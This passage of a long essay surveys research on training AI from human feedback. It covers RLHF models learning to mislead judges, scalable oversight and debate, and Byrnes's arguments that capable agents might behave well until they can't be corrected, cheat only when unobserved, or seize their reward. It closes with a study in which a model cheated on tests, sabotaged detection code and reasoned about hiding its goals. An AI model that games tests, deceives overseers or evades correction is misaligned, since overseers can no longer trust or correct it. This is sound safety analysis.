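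"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the truly best policy does not have the highest judged return, then a policy that does must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds whether the policy began with random weights or with human text. The proof only covers policies that fully maximize the judged return, and a KL penalty can stop a language model before it gets that far.

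Developers who know what their judges can see, and what the judges assume about what they can't see, can build this knowledge into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where ordinary preference learning chose a bad policy, and their method found the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the comparisons did not contain enough information.

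In the case that remained unsolved, an agent can hide error messages while installing a program. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid the messages. The user's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success, and a user who strongly prefers hidden messages could have made the same choices. No learning algorithm can recover the separate values from these comparisons alone, because users with very different preferences would choose identically.

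Some failures of judgment can therefore be much harder to repair than others. Developers can fix some by modeling the judge correctly, but others remain until the judge can see more, as the depth lines helped it do.

### Language models that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared real people's judgments with a better standard of correctness. They trained language models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people without a time limit had established the right answers. In the second, the model wrote short programs, and a full set of tests determined whether each one worked.

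The models first imitated good answers and then trained on a reward meant to resemble human approval. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models fitted to human judgments, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

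Afterwards, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students experienced in programming judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The last column shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

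| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. In one reading condition, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. Evaluators made at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes in the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones.

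The trained models had become better at making wrong answers convincing. In the reading task, they invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. In programming, they wrote code that was hard to read, so people relied on simple tests, which the code passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. An earlier version had passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the judge's first test.

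Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. Since the training algorithm was the same, this suggests the problem came from the reward.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the reading experiment. The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model was not given the passage. Under these conditions, the model can't learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't identify correct answers, so the model can only learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the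 question.

They then repeated the version with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original version. In the repeat, it rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

Their experiment does not show that the missing text caused the reward hacking. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. Something else they had changed must have contributed. They had the resources for only a few runs, tested one of the three conditions and did not repeat the study with human judges. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version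 of the critique, Wen's team replies that many developers have to shorten texts, and that they deliberately hid the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to read it.

Neither version of the reading experiment tests the situation that matters most for capable agents, in which the agent has information its judges lack and could earn approval either by being right or by being convincing. In the original version, neither the policy nor the reward model had enough text to find the right answer, and in the corrected version both did. The programming task comes closer, because the policy saw most problems in full while the reward depended on only two simple tests. Here too, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat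 surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result, so it is now the stronger half of the original evidence.

### Training on labels that are known to be poor

Wentworth names another study as a good example of testing against something better than the training labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human judge with a weak language model and asked how much a stronger model could learn from it. The experiment had three steps:

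1. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers. It then labeled new examples, with many mistakes.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model closed:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

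If the small supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels 70%, and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the copy, so the share is one half. A student that reproduced all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would also score 60%, and the share would be zero.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 did better than that model. It typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. With an extra training term that rewarded confident predictions, it typically recovered nearly 80%. A model trained on flawed judgments is therefore not always limited to the level of its judge.

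The results were poor on the task closest to preference learning, predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT. No method worked consistently in every setting, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary preference learning would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion. Its bounds imply that the main limits come from the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective, and that a student should not train for too long on poor labels.

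This result may well not carry over to agents trained without human data. Burns and colleagues explain the students' success by pretraining, which had already supplied the ability that the weak labels only had to draw out. Drawing it out may have been unusually easy, since human text contains many examples of people performing the tasks well. An agent trained from scratch may learn a great deal about its environment, but it will not have read thousands of examples of people distinguishing good work from bad.

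The students also learned from a fixed set of labels, not from the supervisor's grades on their own outputs, so they could not learn by trial and error what would fool the supervisor. In that respect, their task was easier than the robot hand's, where the judges' mistakes determined which behavior training reinforced.

### Recent attempts to help the judges

Researchers have also tried to improve the judging. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The aim is for an honest debater to point out the flaws in a false argument, even when the judge would not have found them alone.

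Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 human decisions across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Non-expert participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, a setup that Carro and colleagues treat as a stand-in for ordinary preference learning.

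This result is encouraging, but guessing between two statements would give 50%. The researchers had also chosen the questions so that about half of the participants would start with a false general belief. Debate corrected many of those beliefs, but the judges were still wrong about two times in five. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall could be chance. These results matter because human judges are expensive, and developers who want continuing feedback on a large scale will be tempted to use AI judges.

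Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of checking it. One independent critique supplied most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

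A critic therefore has to be better than the judge at recognizing good work. This condition is hard to meet for agents that learn without human data. The debaters and critics in these experiments were language models, trained on human text and able to explain themselves in words. An agent that learned only from its own experience might be unable to defend its actions in words, so developers would need a separate language model to criticize those actions. If the agent had discovered strategies unknown to people, that critic might understand them no better than the judge does.

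*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and a stronger system grows. It measures ability with Elo ratings, under which a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent would expect to score about ten points out of eleven. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for detecting deliberately planted flaws in code, and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger. These are games between language models, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work, but the large differences suggest that success depends heavily on the task and the form of oversight.

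Simpler forms of help also affect how well people judge AI output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking whether AI-written statements were true. Combining human and AI ratings based on the AI rater's confidence gave better results than using either alone. People relied too much on the AI system when shown its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when shown only search results and evidence.

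Another approach divides the judging among specialists. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure the heart is not the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a way to combine many partial judgments like this into an unbiased estimate of how often an AI system is right, without requiring anyone to know the full answer to a question.

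Most of these studies tested how well judges decide, without training a policy on the improved decisions. Training is the harder test, because it pushes the policy toward whatever flaws the judges still miss. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train a policy, with different results. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that training with debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

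*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Most protocols break a hard question into smaller ones and assume that one person can answer each clearly and correctly, but in some fields, including research on whether an AI system is safe, experts may disagree even on the smaller questions.

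### Two conclusions from the limits of human judgment

People who agree that human judgment sets the limit can still disagree about what the early successes show. The hopeful view is that the training method already works and will carry over to harder tasks once people can judge them.

The sceptical conclusion is that the early tasks left out the hard part, which is training an agent when good and bad work look the same. On this view, success on easily judged tasks was to be expected and is very weak evidence about other tasks. Preference learning may still succeed on harder tasks, but the early results are no reason to expect it to.

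So far, the strongest evidence for the hopeful conclusion comes from tasks where someone could check the answer. The robot hand stopped cheating after researchers gave the judges depth lines. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on true correctness mostly removed the problem, and in the corrected reading task, a reward model with access to the passage accompanied a large gain in accuracy. In each case, researchers knew what the judges were missing and could supply it. Support for the sceptical conclusion comes from tasks where nobody can supply what is missing, such as questions that divide experts, and from the falling success rates in Engels's games.

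A better test would be to train agents from random weights on a long task with a hidden measure of success, such as running a simulated factory where careless maintenance causes damage much later. Unaided judges would evaluate one group of agents, judges helped by critics or specialists would evaluate a second, and a program with access to the hidden measure would evaluate a third. If the hopeful conclusion is right, helping the judges should bring their agents' true performance close to that of the agents evaluated by the program, and it should continue to do so as the agents become more capable and train for longer.

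The sceptical conclusion would gain support if approval kept rising while true performance stalled, or if each more capable agent found new ways to fool judges whose help had been enough for the previous one. Repeating the experiment with agents that had first imitated human operators would show whether that human prior makes the judges harder to fool, as Davis's Simplicia hopes, or easier, as Wentworth fears.

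If agents judged by the program also failed, better human judgment would not be enough. Small examples already exist, including the Atari agents that exploited frozen reward models fitted to perfect labels and the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin after training on a correct reward.

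## Theoretical arguments about capable agents with no human prior

Nobody has trained a highly capable agent from random weights on human feedback, so predictions about one must come from theory. The most hopeful predictions come from people who want to build such agents. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) sketch a way for users to steer an agent that learns mostly from its own experience. Their method closely resembles the training loop of 2017.

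### User feedback on top of measured rewards

Silver and Sutton object to the usual way of rewarding language models, in which an expert judges an answer or plan before anyone has seen its consequences. They think an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the actual consequences. For example, exam results could reward a language tutor, and carbon dioxide measurements could reward an agent that works on global warming. People can also supply grounded rewards, such as by saying whether a cake they have eaten was tasty. Silver and Sutton consider this better feedback than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

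A single measured signal would not let users direct the agent to whatever goal they have in mind. The proposal therefore adds a neural network that computes a reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network.

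Suppose the network gives a fitness agent one point per thousand steps the user takes and one point per hour of sleep. Sensible coaching produces 8,000 steps and seven hours of sleep, for 15 points. Waking the user before dawn for a long walk produces 14,000 steps and five hours of sleep, for 19 points, so the agent learns to wake the user early. The tired user complains, and the network raises the reward for each hour of sleep to four points. Sensible coaching now earns 36 points and the early walk earns 34, so the agent lets the user sleep.

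| | 2017 experiments | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Choices between two clips | Reports such as how satisfied the user is |
| What the feedback adjusts | A network that outputs rewards | A network that outputs rewards |
| Amount of feedback | Less than 1% of the agent's interactions | "A small amount of human data" |
| When people give it | Throughout training | While the agent learns, possibly over its whole lifetime |
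| Length of the tasks | Seconds or minutes | Up to months or years |

Silver and Sutton cite the 2017 paper only as a source of the feedback methods now used for language models, which they call very effective but limiting. Still, their main safety argument relies on the same kind of repair that worked in Atari, because they argue that people can often correct a misaligned reward function gradually by trial and error. If an agent is making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They add that an agent that learns continuously could notice it is causing distress and change its behavior. They also argue that real-world experiments take time, which may slow any self-improvement.

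They also concede that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make agents harder to interpret. They say more research is needed and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

Under the proposal, a user who lives with the results can report a harm that no two-second clip would have shown, such as a stack of boxes that collapses ten minutes later. In this respect it improves on the 2017 loop, but it also puts the user inside the agent's environment. The 2017 judges sat outside the game, where the agent could not influence them. A fitness agent can talk to its user, and a more powerful agent could pressure or deceive that user.

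Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He finds the proposal vague and says he may have misread it, but his central objection is that adjusting the reward helps only if some available setting is safe. He calls the range of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". In one of his examples, an agent takes the user's step tracker and attaches it to a paint shaker. If, in the fitness example, this registers 40,000 steps while the user still sleeps seven hours, the trick earns more reward than honest coaching whenever the network gives steps a positive weight, however it weighs sleep.

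A user who finds the tracker on the shaker can complain, and the network could learn to check the step count against the user's location. Online feedback removed exploits in Atari this way. Byrnes expects that an agent with a more flexible reward would still find exploits, though different ones, and he thinks complaints would eventually stop working.

### Learning about people without acquiring their motives

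Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, starts by asking where an AI system's competent behavior comes from. In his invented example, a language model is asked for a difficult proof. With random weights, its chance of producing a correct one is about 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict human text raises this to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. The whole increase takes about 164 doublings, and learning to predict human text accounts for about 156 of them. The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why he regards reinforcement learning in language models as mostly selecting among human behaviors the model already has.

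An agent trained from scratch has no such stock of human behavior, but it can still learn about people by observing them. Byrnes gives the example of a man named Ahmed, who stands in a queue and gets ice cream a few minutes later. An observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wanted some, which is useful if the observer already likes ice cream. But this gives the observer no reason to queue just because Ahmed did, or to care whether Ahmed gets his ice cream. An agent can also use knowledge of what others want to harm them, as hunters do with animals.

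Most people care somewhat about other people and like to fit in. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he regards as part of the brain's reward function. An agent trained from scratch would have only the drives that its developers put into its reward. If kindness earned reward in 95% of cases, he would expect the agent to be kind in those cases and not in the other 5%.

This part of the argument barely affects the Atari and robot results. The Hopper learned to backflip with no human habits to draw on, so preference learning can convey a visible goal without a human prior. The Hopper's success does not show how such an agent would treat people, because the simulator contained no people.

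Byrnes also thinks kindness can arise without imitation. He regards humans as reinforcement learners who imitate others only when they want to, and some humans are kind. In *Foom & Doom 2* he guesses that the human genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what that code would be, and finding it is one of his main research interests. He thinks a safe reward function for a capable agent probably exists, but says developers should allow for the possibility that it doesn't.

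A reader who commented on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton was more pessimistic about training from scratch, arguing that reinforcement learning within a single lifetime teaches an agent to care only about its own reward. The reader thought people care about the world because most of the learning happened through evolution and culture before they were born, so an artificial agent would also have to inherit its concern, by design or by imitation. Byrnes disagreed because he thinks reinforcement learners ordinarily come to want real things that have tended to precede reward. If he is right, the lack of a human prior makes the choice of reward much more important but does not by itself rule out alignment.

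### Correction that the agent can foresee

Reinforcement learning has produced impressive agents even though nobody has a general solution to reward hacking. Byrnes attributes this to what he calls the "usual agent debugging loop," in which developers stop a misbehaving agent, change its reward or environment, and retrain it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A developer could respond by rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course.

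He expects this loop to keep working for a while and then fail suddenly. An agent that plans well in the real world accounts for likely obstacles, just as a person packs a lunch if they expect the cafeteria to be closed. If the agent is pursuing something its developers don't want, one obstacle is that they shut down agents that misbehave. The agent can avoid being shut down by behaving well until the developers can no longer intervene.

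The fitness example shows the incentive. At the corrected reward, honest coaching earns 36 points a day and the paint shaker earns 68, so the agent gains 32 points for each day it uses the shaker instead. If it uses the shaker from the first day, and the user notices after three days and fixes the reward, it gains 96 points. If it coaches honestly for 60 days, until the user has stopped checking, and then uses the shaker for the other 305 days of the year, it gains 9,760. The second plan looks better to an agent that gives enough weight to rewards several months away and can predict what the user will do, even if it has no hostility towards the user.

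Under the 2017 settings, the Atari agents discounted future reward too steeply to benefit from waiting, and the game screen contained no information about the judges. Their exploits therefore stayed visible, and judges could rate them poorly.

The finding that continuing feedback removes exploits still holds for agents of this kind, and may hold for much stronger agents as long as they plan over short periods or know nothing about their own training. It cannot support predictions about an agent that understands the correction process. Early failures to hide bad behavior might warn developers that an agent had reached this stage, but Byrnes fears they would treat such a failure as another bug, train it away and count that as a success.

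A more optimistic commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a sympathizer of Silver might answer that alignment is a real problem and the 2025 sketch does not solve it, but developers will have time to work on it before agents can do irreversible damage. The commenter did not claim to hold this view and called it the central point of disagreement. Byrnes answered that nobody knows the problem has a practical solution until somebody finds one. This is a reason for caution. He predicts that the debugging loop will fail once agents become able to evade correction, but his argument doesn't establish when, or at what level of ability, that will happen.

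### Feedback that comes after the act

Even an agent that does not set out to evade anyone can act on a bad plan before feedback reaches it. The reward function scores what has happened, but an agent that plans has to judge things it hasn't done yet. It does so with a learned value function, which estimates how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, training corrects the estimate after each step:

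new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received + discounted estimate for the next situation − old estimate).

The constant α sets how much the agent corrects its estimate. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent estimates that a new plan is worth 10. It carries out the plan, and the reward plus the discounted estimate for what comes next comes to −90. The estimate falls to 10 + 0.5 × (−90 − 10) = −40, and the agent is unlikely to try the plan again.

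Lowering the estimate afterward is enough if the plan was a foolish move in a game, but it is too late if the agent has already copied itself onto computers that its developers don't control or changed its own reward function. Byrnes stresses that inventive agents will often consider plans unlike anything they have tried, which is where a learned estimate is least reliable.

His clearest example of a value function overriding a reward function is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would feel good, so the brain's reward function would favor it, but the person never takes it because they expect addiction to be bad. Some people with an addiction go further and take medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effect of opioids. This is sensible for the person, but an agent that behaved the same way would avoid the experiences its programmer meant it to learn from and edit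 the rewards meant to guide it.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes limits this worry to irreversible actions and to experiences the agent deliberately avoids, because an agent that keeps learning otherwise corrects its mistakes as it makes them. He thinks language model researchers overestimate the problem because they usually picture a model that stops learning before people use it. If he is right, the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are less worrying than they first appear. Had they kept training with the coin in new places, missing rewards would have lowered the value they assigned to running to the end of the level.

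Each 2018 agent chose its moves using a network that estimated future reward, the component that worries Byrnes. But no action in an Atari game lets the agent copy itself or edit its reward, and every lost game restarts. The experiments show that feedback after the act is enough when every act is reversible. They provide no evidence about a single disastrous act that later feedback could not undo.

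### Why better judges would not be enough

Byrnes thinks that giving the reward model better labels and otherwise keeping the method would be inadequate, because poor human judgment is not the only obstacle. A reward model trained on human verdicts can penalize only the bad behavior that people detect. The agent can avoid the penalty by not doing bad things or by not getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to end up aiming not to get caught.

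Suppose an agent has 1,000 chances to cheat. Successful cheating earns one point, and the judges deduct ten points whenever they see cheating. They see 900 of the chances and never misjudge what they see. An agent that never cheats gains nothing from these chances, while an agent that cheats only on the 100 unseen ones gains 100 points. If better tools let the judges see 990 chances, selective cheating still gains ten points. Better judging reduces the advantage of selective cheating, but an honest agent never scores higher than a selective cheat.

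This result depends on the agent's ability to tell when people can see it. With 990 chances visible, an agent that cheats at random loses 9.89 points per attempt on average, so training would teach it to stop. An agent gains from cheating only if it is right more than about 91% of the time (ten times out of eleven) when it predicts that nobody can see. The Atari agents could not make this prediction, so better judges would have been enough to stop any cheating a judge could recognize. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object fits this pattern, since the behavior stopped once depth lines exposed it.

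Developers can also stage opportunities to cheat that look unobserved and penalize agents that take them. This makes the agent's predictions less reliable and may deter cheating as long as the agent cannot tell staged opportunities from real ones. Byrnes accepts such tests as a sanity check but not as a plan, because a capable agent may learn to tell them apart.

He also doubts that people could judge such an agent by sampling its work, even with help from other AI systems. In *Foom & Doom 2* he imagines an agent that has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company. Each decision builds on what the agent has learned about the business, so a supervisor who checks one decision in a thousand would have to reconstruct most of the project to understand that decision. The 2017 judges, by contrast, could evaluate each clip by itself.

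One common answer is to optimize the reward less strongly, as developers of language models do with a KL penalty. Byrnes thinks preference learning in language models needs this weak optimization to succeed, but that an agent trained from scratch can't rely on it. The reward has to produce all of that agent's behavior, so weak optimization would leave it "writhing around". The Hopper is a small-scale example, since it had no earlier skill to preserve.

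Another answer is to reward only short-term results, as in the MONA experiments. Byrnes agrees that an agent rewarded for improving someone's fitness over the next hour would have less reason to seize control of its user. But it would also lose the ability to make good long-term plans, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's agents. He thinks, with regret, that really capable AI will probably need long-term goals.

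In his own research, Byrnes looks for rewards he calls "non-behaviorist", which depend partly on what the agent is thinking, as he believes human social drives do. Such a reward could in principle treat an honest agent differently from one that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, even while both behave identically. Developers would need to read the agent's thoughts reliably, and Byrnes does not claim to have a working design.

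The cheating example shows that selective cheating can earn more reward, but it does not prove that training will produce an agent that cheats selectively. Such an agent has to predict its observers, which is harder than being honest. It also has to be rewarded for unseen cheating during training or work out the strategy by reasoning. Whether training produces such an agent therefore depends largely on how reward shapes the agent's goals.

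### Whether an agent trained on reward comes to seek it

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argues that people read too much into the word "reward". In the methods he has in mind, the reward controls how strongly training changes the policy. The simplest version, an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE, updates the policy's weights by

change in weights = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the chosen action more likely.

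Training strengthens an action twice as much when its reward is two as when its reward is one, and makes the action less likely when its reward is negative. The policy can learn this way without representing the reward, and it behaves the same way if developers switch the reward off after training. An agent may therefore learn the behavior that people rewarded without coming to want reward or approval.

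This describes the 2017 robots well. The Hopper's policy chose how to move its joints using information about its body. It had no information about judges, so "it learned to flip" is a better description than "it learned to please people". If capable agents learned in the same way, comparisons might give them the intended aims directly, and the lack of a human prior would matter less.

Turner claims less about the agents that Silver and Sutton want. He argues against the idea that a language model would start scheming against its developers after only pretraining and light preference training, and he explicitly excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous. A reader asked him about training an AI system for an extremely long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it pursued goals in many kinds of situations. He replied that this could be a very bad idea, because training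 for agency may well produce agency, though he did not think it would obviously lead to disaster by default. His argument removes a weak reason for expecting agents to seek reward, but it does not establish what agents built for long-term autonomy would want.

Other researchers object that some algorithms do search for reward. AlphaZero examines possible continuations of a game before it moves. If it searched far enough, it would reach final positions, where the reward depends on who won, and it would abandon a habit such as capturing pieces whenever that habit led to a loss. Turner replied that AlphaZero relies on a learned network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and this network may give high scores to positions with features that were associated with winning in the past. Both points can be true of the same program, since learned habits affect its moves less as the search gets deeper.

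Byrnes accepts part of Turner's position. In the discussion under his post, he says that reinforcement learners tend to want noticeable things in the world that have come shortly before reward, and not primarily the reward signal itself. For example, he expects an agent that earns reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall to want the button pressed. It might well refuse to open the wall and short-circuit the wire, because that would destroy the thing it values, but it would still try to take control of the button. His argument does not depend on whether the agent is ruthless because it thinks about reward or because ruthlessness seems right to it.

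The disagreement is therefore narrower than it seems. Both men allow that training can make an agent want something other than reward. The Hopper's backflip was both the behavior people wanted and the event just before reward, so an agent that wanted one also wanted the other. For a household assistant, the event just before reward might be a user saying they are happy, and the assistant can get the user to say that without making them happy.

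### Whether early feedback could fix an agent's motives

A commenter on Byrnes's post offered a more hopeful reply, suggesting that AI researchers might reasonably expect that people can shape an agent while it is still too weak to deceive them. While the agent's values were forming, every attempt to force or trick people into giving praise would fail and earn negative feedback. The agent would learn not to try, and by the time it could deceive people, it would no longer want to. Frequent feedback should help, because it leaves fewer unintended ways to succeed than a single reward at the end of a long task.

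Byrnes responds that algorithms good enough to run companies or do original science would have to explore as widely as an AlphaZero-style chess program does, and would not remain stuck with the first habits they learned. Such a program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but can still discover later that sacrificing the queen wins in some positions. He makes a similar point about people. Nobody 100,000 years ago ate ice cream or played video games, but people who were good at finding what they enjoyed eventually invented both.

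His own example of the addictive drug is a partial counterexample. People who refuse the drug protect their present motives by avoiding the experience that would change them. An agent that sincerely wanted to be honest might likewise refuse to experiment with deception, even if deception would earn more reward, so early feedback could have a lasting effect. But an agent with a bad motive would protect it just as firmly, so developers would need to know which motive the agent had learned before it started doing so. The commenter who raised the idea of early value formation was not confident about this either, and expected an agent to learn a complicated substitute for the intended goal that would go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

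Experiments with trained agents provide some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. Atari agents dropped their early exploits once corrected, but the language models of Wolf and colleagues often could not recover from early exploitation. Feedback on a beginner's play also failed to convey the whole goal to the 2017 Pong agents that received all their comparisons at the start. Feedback about deception may have the same problem if people give it while the agent is still too weak to deceive anyone.

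### Whether reward hacking would stop progress first

Reward hacking might also prevent dangerous agents from becoming capable at all. Another commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that AlphaZero succeeded in games whose rules left almost nothing to exploit, unlike most valuable work. The commenter imagined a company that uses a million AI agents to do AI research. If the agents produce convincing papers whose methods don't work, and programs that pass their tests but fail in use, progress stops until someone solves reward hacking. That solution might also help with alignment.

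Some of the 2018 results support this. Agents that exploited a frozen reward model became useless before they became very capable, so anyone who wanted an agent that played well had to fix the reward.

Byrnes replies that developers can fix rewards well enough to make money without solving the deeper problem. He proposes a button that delivers reward. The owner tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after the money has arrived and careful checks have found nothing wrong, so the agent gets no reward for plausible plans or flattering reports. The owner doesn't need to understand the business, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The approach requires algorithms that can learn from very rare rewards, which he expects researchers to develop on the way to human-level AI.

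The arrangement would work until the agent became able to seize the button. Byrnes compares it to controlling someone by supplying an addictive drug. The arrangement also would not produce reliable alignment research, because the owner can't check research as easily as a bank balance. The agent would learn to produce arguments that convince the owner, whether or not they are correct. Byrnes notes that experts have disagreed about alignment for years, so some of them must find wrong arguments convincing.

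The commenter replied that human checking would remove much of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that the project in his example is fully automated, because the owner judges only the final result. They also disagreed about how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one, which the commenter thought was a large difference in many fields. The commenter added that if an agent had been able to seize the button for a year and hadn't, that would be strong evidence for optimism. Byrnes agreed, but he was describing an agent that leaves the button alone only because it can't reach it.

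Reward hacking will probably slow some projects, since a product that visibly cheats its owner is hard to sell. But this would protect people only if the fixes that make agents useful worked equally well on behavior that owners cannot observe. The Atari repairs met this condition only because every harmful behavior that mattered was visible and lowered the score. A more capable agent could do profitable work while hiding a harmful aim, and developers under commercial pressure would then correct problems in the work without removing the aim.

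### Jan Leike on the change from games to language models

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers, compared the two training routes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), while leading alignment research at OpenAI. He recalled that a few years earlier, the likely path to very capable AI had seemed to be training agents from scratch in many games and simulated worlds. These agents would have pursued simple goals, such as survival or winning, and known little about human values. Developers would have had to create a suitable objective from nothing and teach the agents how people think and what they care about.

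He thought language models made the task much easier because they already contain detailed knowledge of human preferences, do not start out pursuing goals of their own, and had proved surprisingly easy to train to behave better. He had helped show that preference learning works from a random start, but much of his optimism came from starting with a language model instead.

Leike and Byrnes agree that agents trained from scratch would be harder to align. Leike was concerned largely with what such agents would not know about people. An agent could gain that knowledge by spending years among people. Byrnes argues that the knowledge would not help unless the agent also had a reason to care about people, and that an agent without one could use the knowledge to manipulate them more effectively.

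## What has been observed as language models receive more reinforcement learning

All current frontier language models first learned to predict human text, so they cannot show how a capable agent with no human prior would behave. They can offer a hint, because developers now follow that first stage with much more reinforcement learning than they used to, much of it on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. If long reinforcement learning weakens the habits a model learned from people, there should be some sign of this in recent models. Byrnes expects those habits to weaken, and predicts that models will behave more callously as reinforcement learning accounts for more of what they do.

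Cheating by these models is direct evidence about preference learning only if the reward came from people or from a reward model trained on their choices. In most documented cases, the models exploited badly written automatic tests, from which we can learn little about human judges.

### A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a language model learn to cheat and then looked for other changes in its behavior. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in a prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because those cheats would work on them. Automatic tests supplied the reward.

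The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations the coding tasks did not cover. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, roughly half of its responses included private reasoning about hiding them to seem safe.

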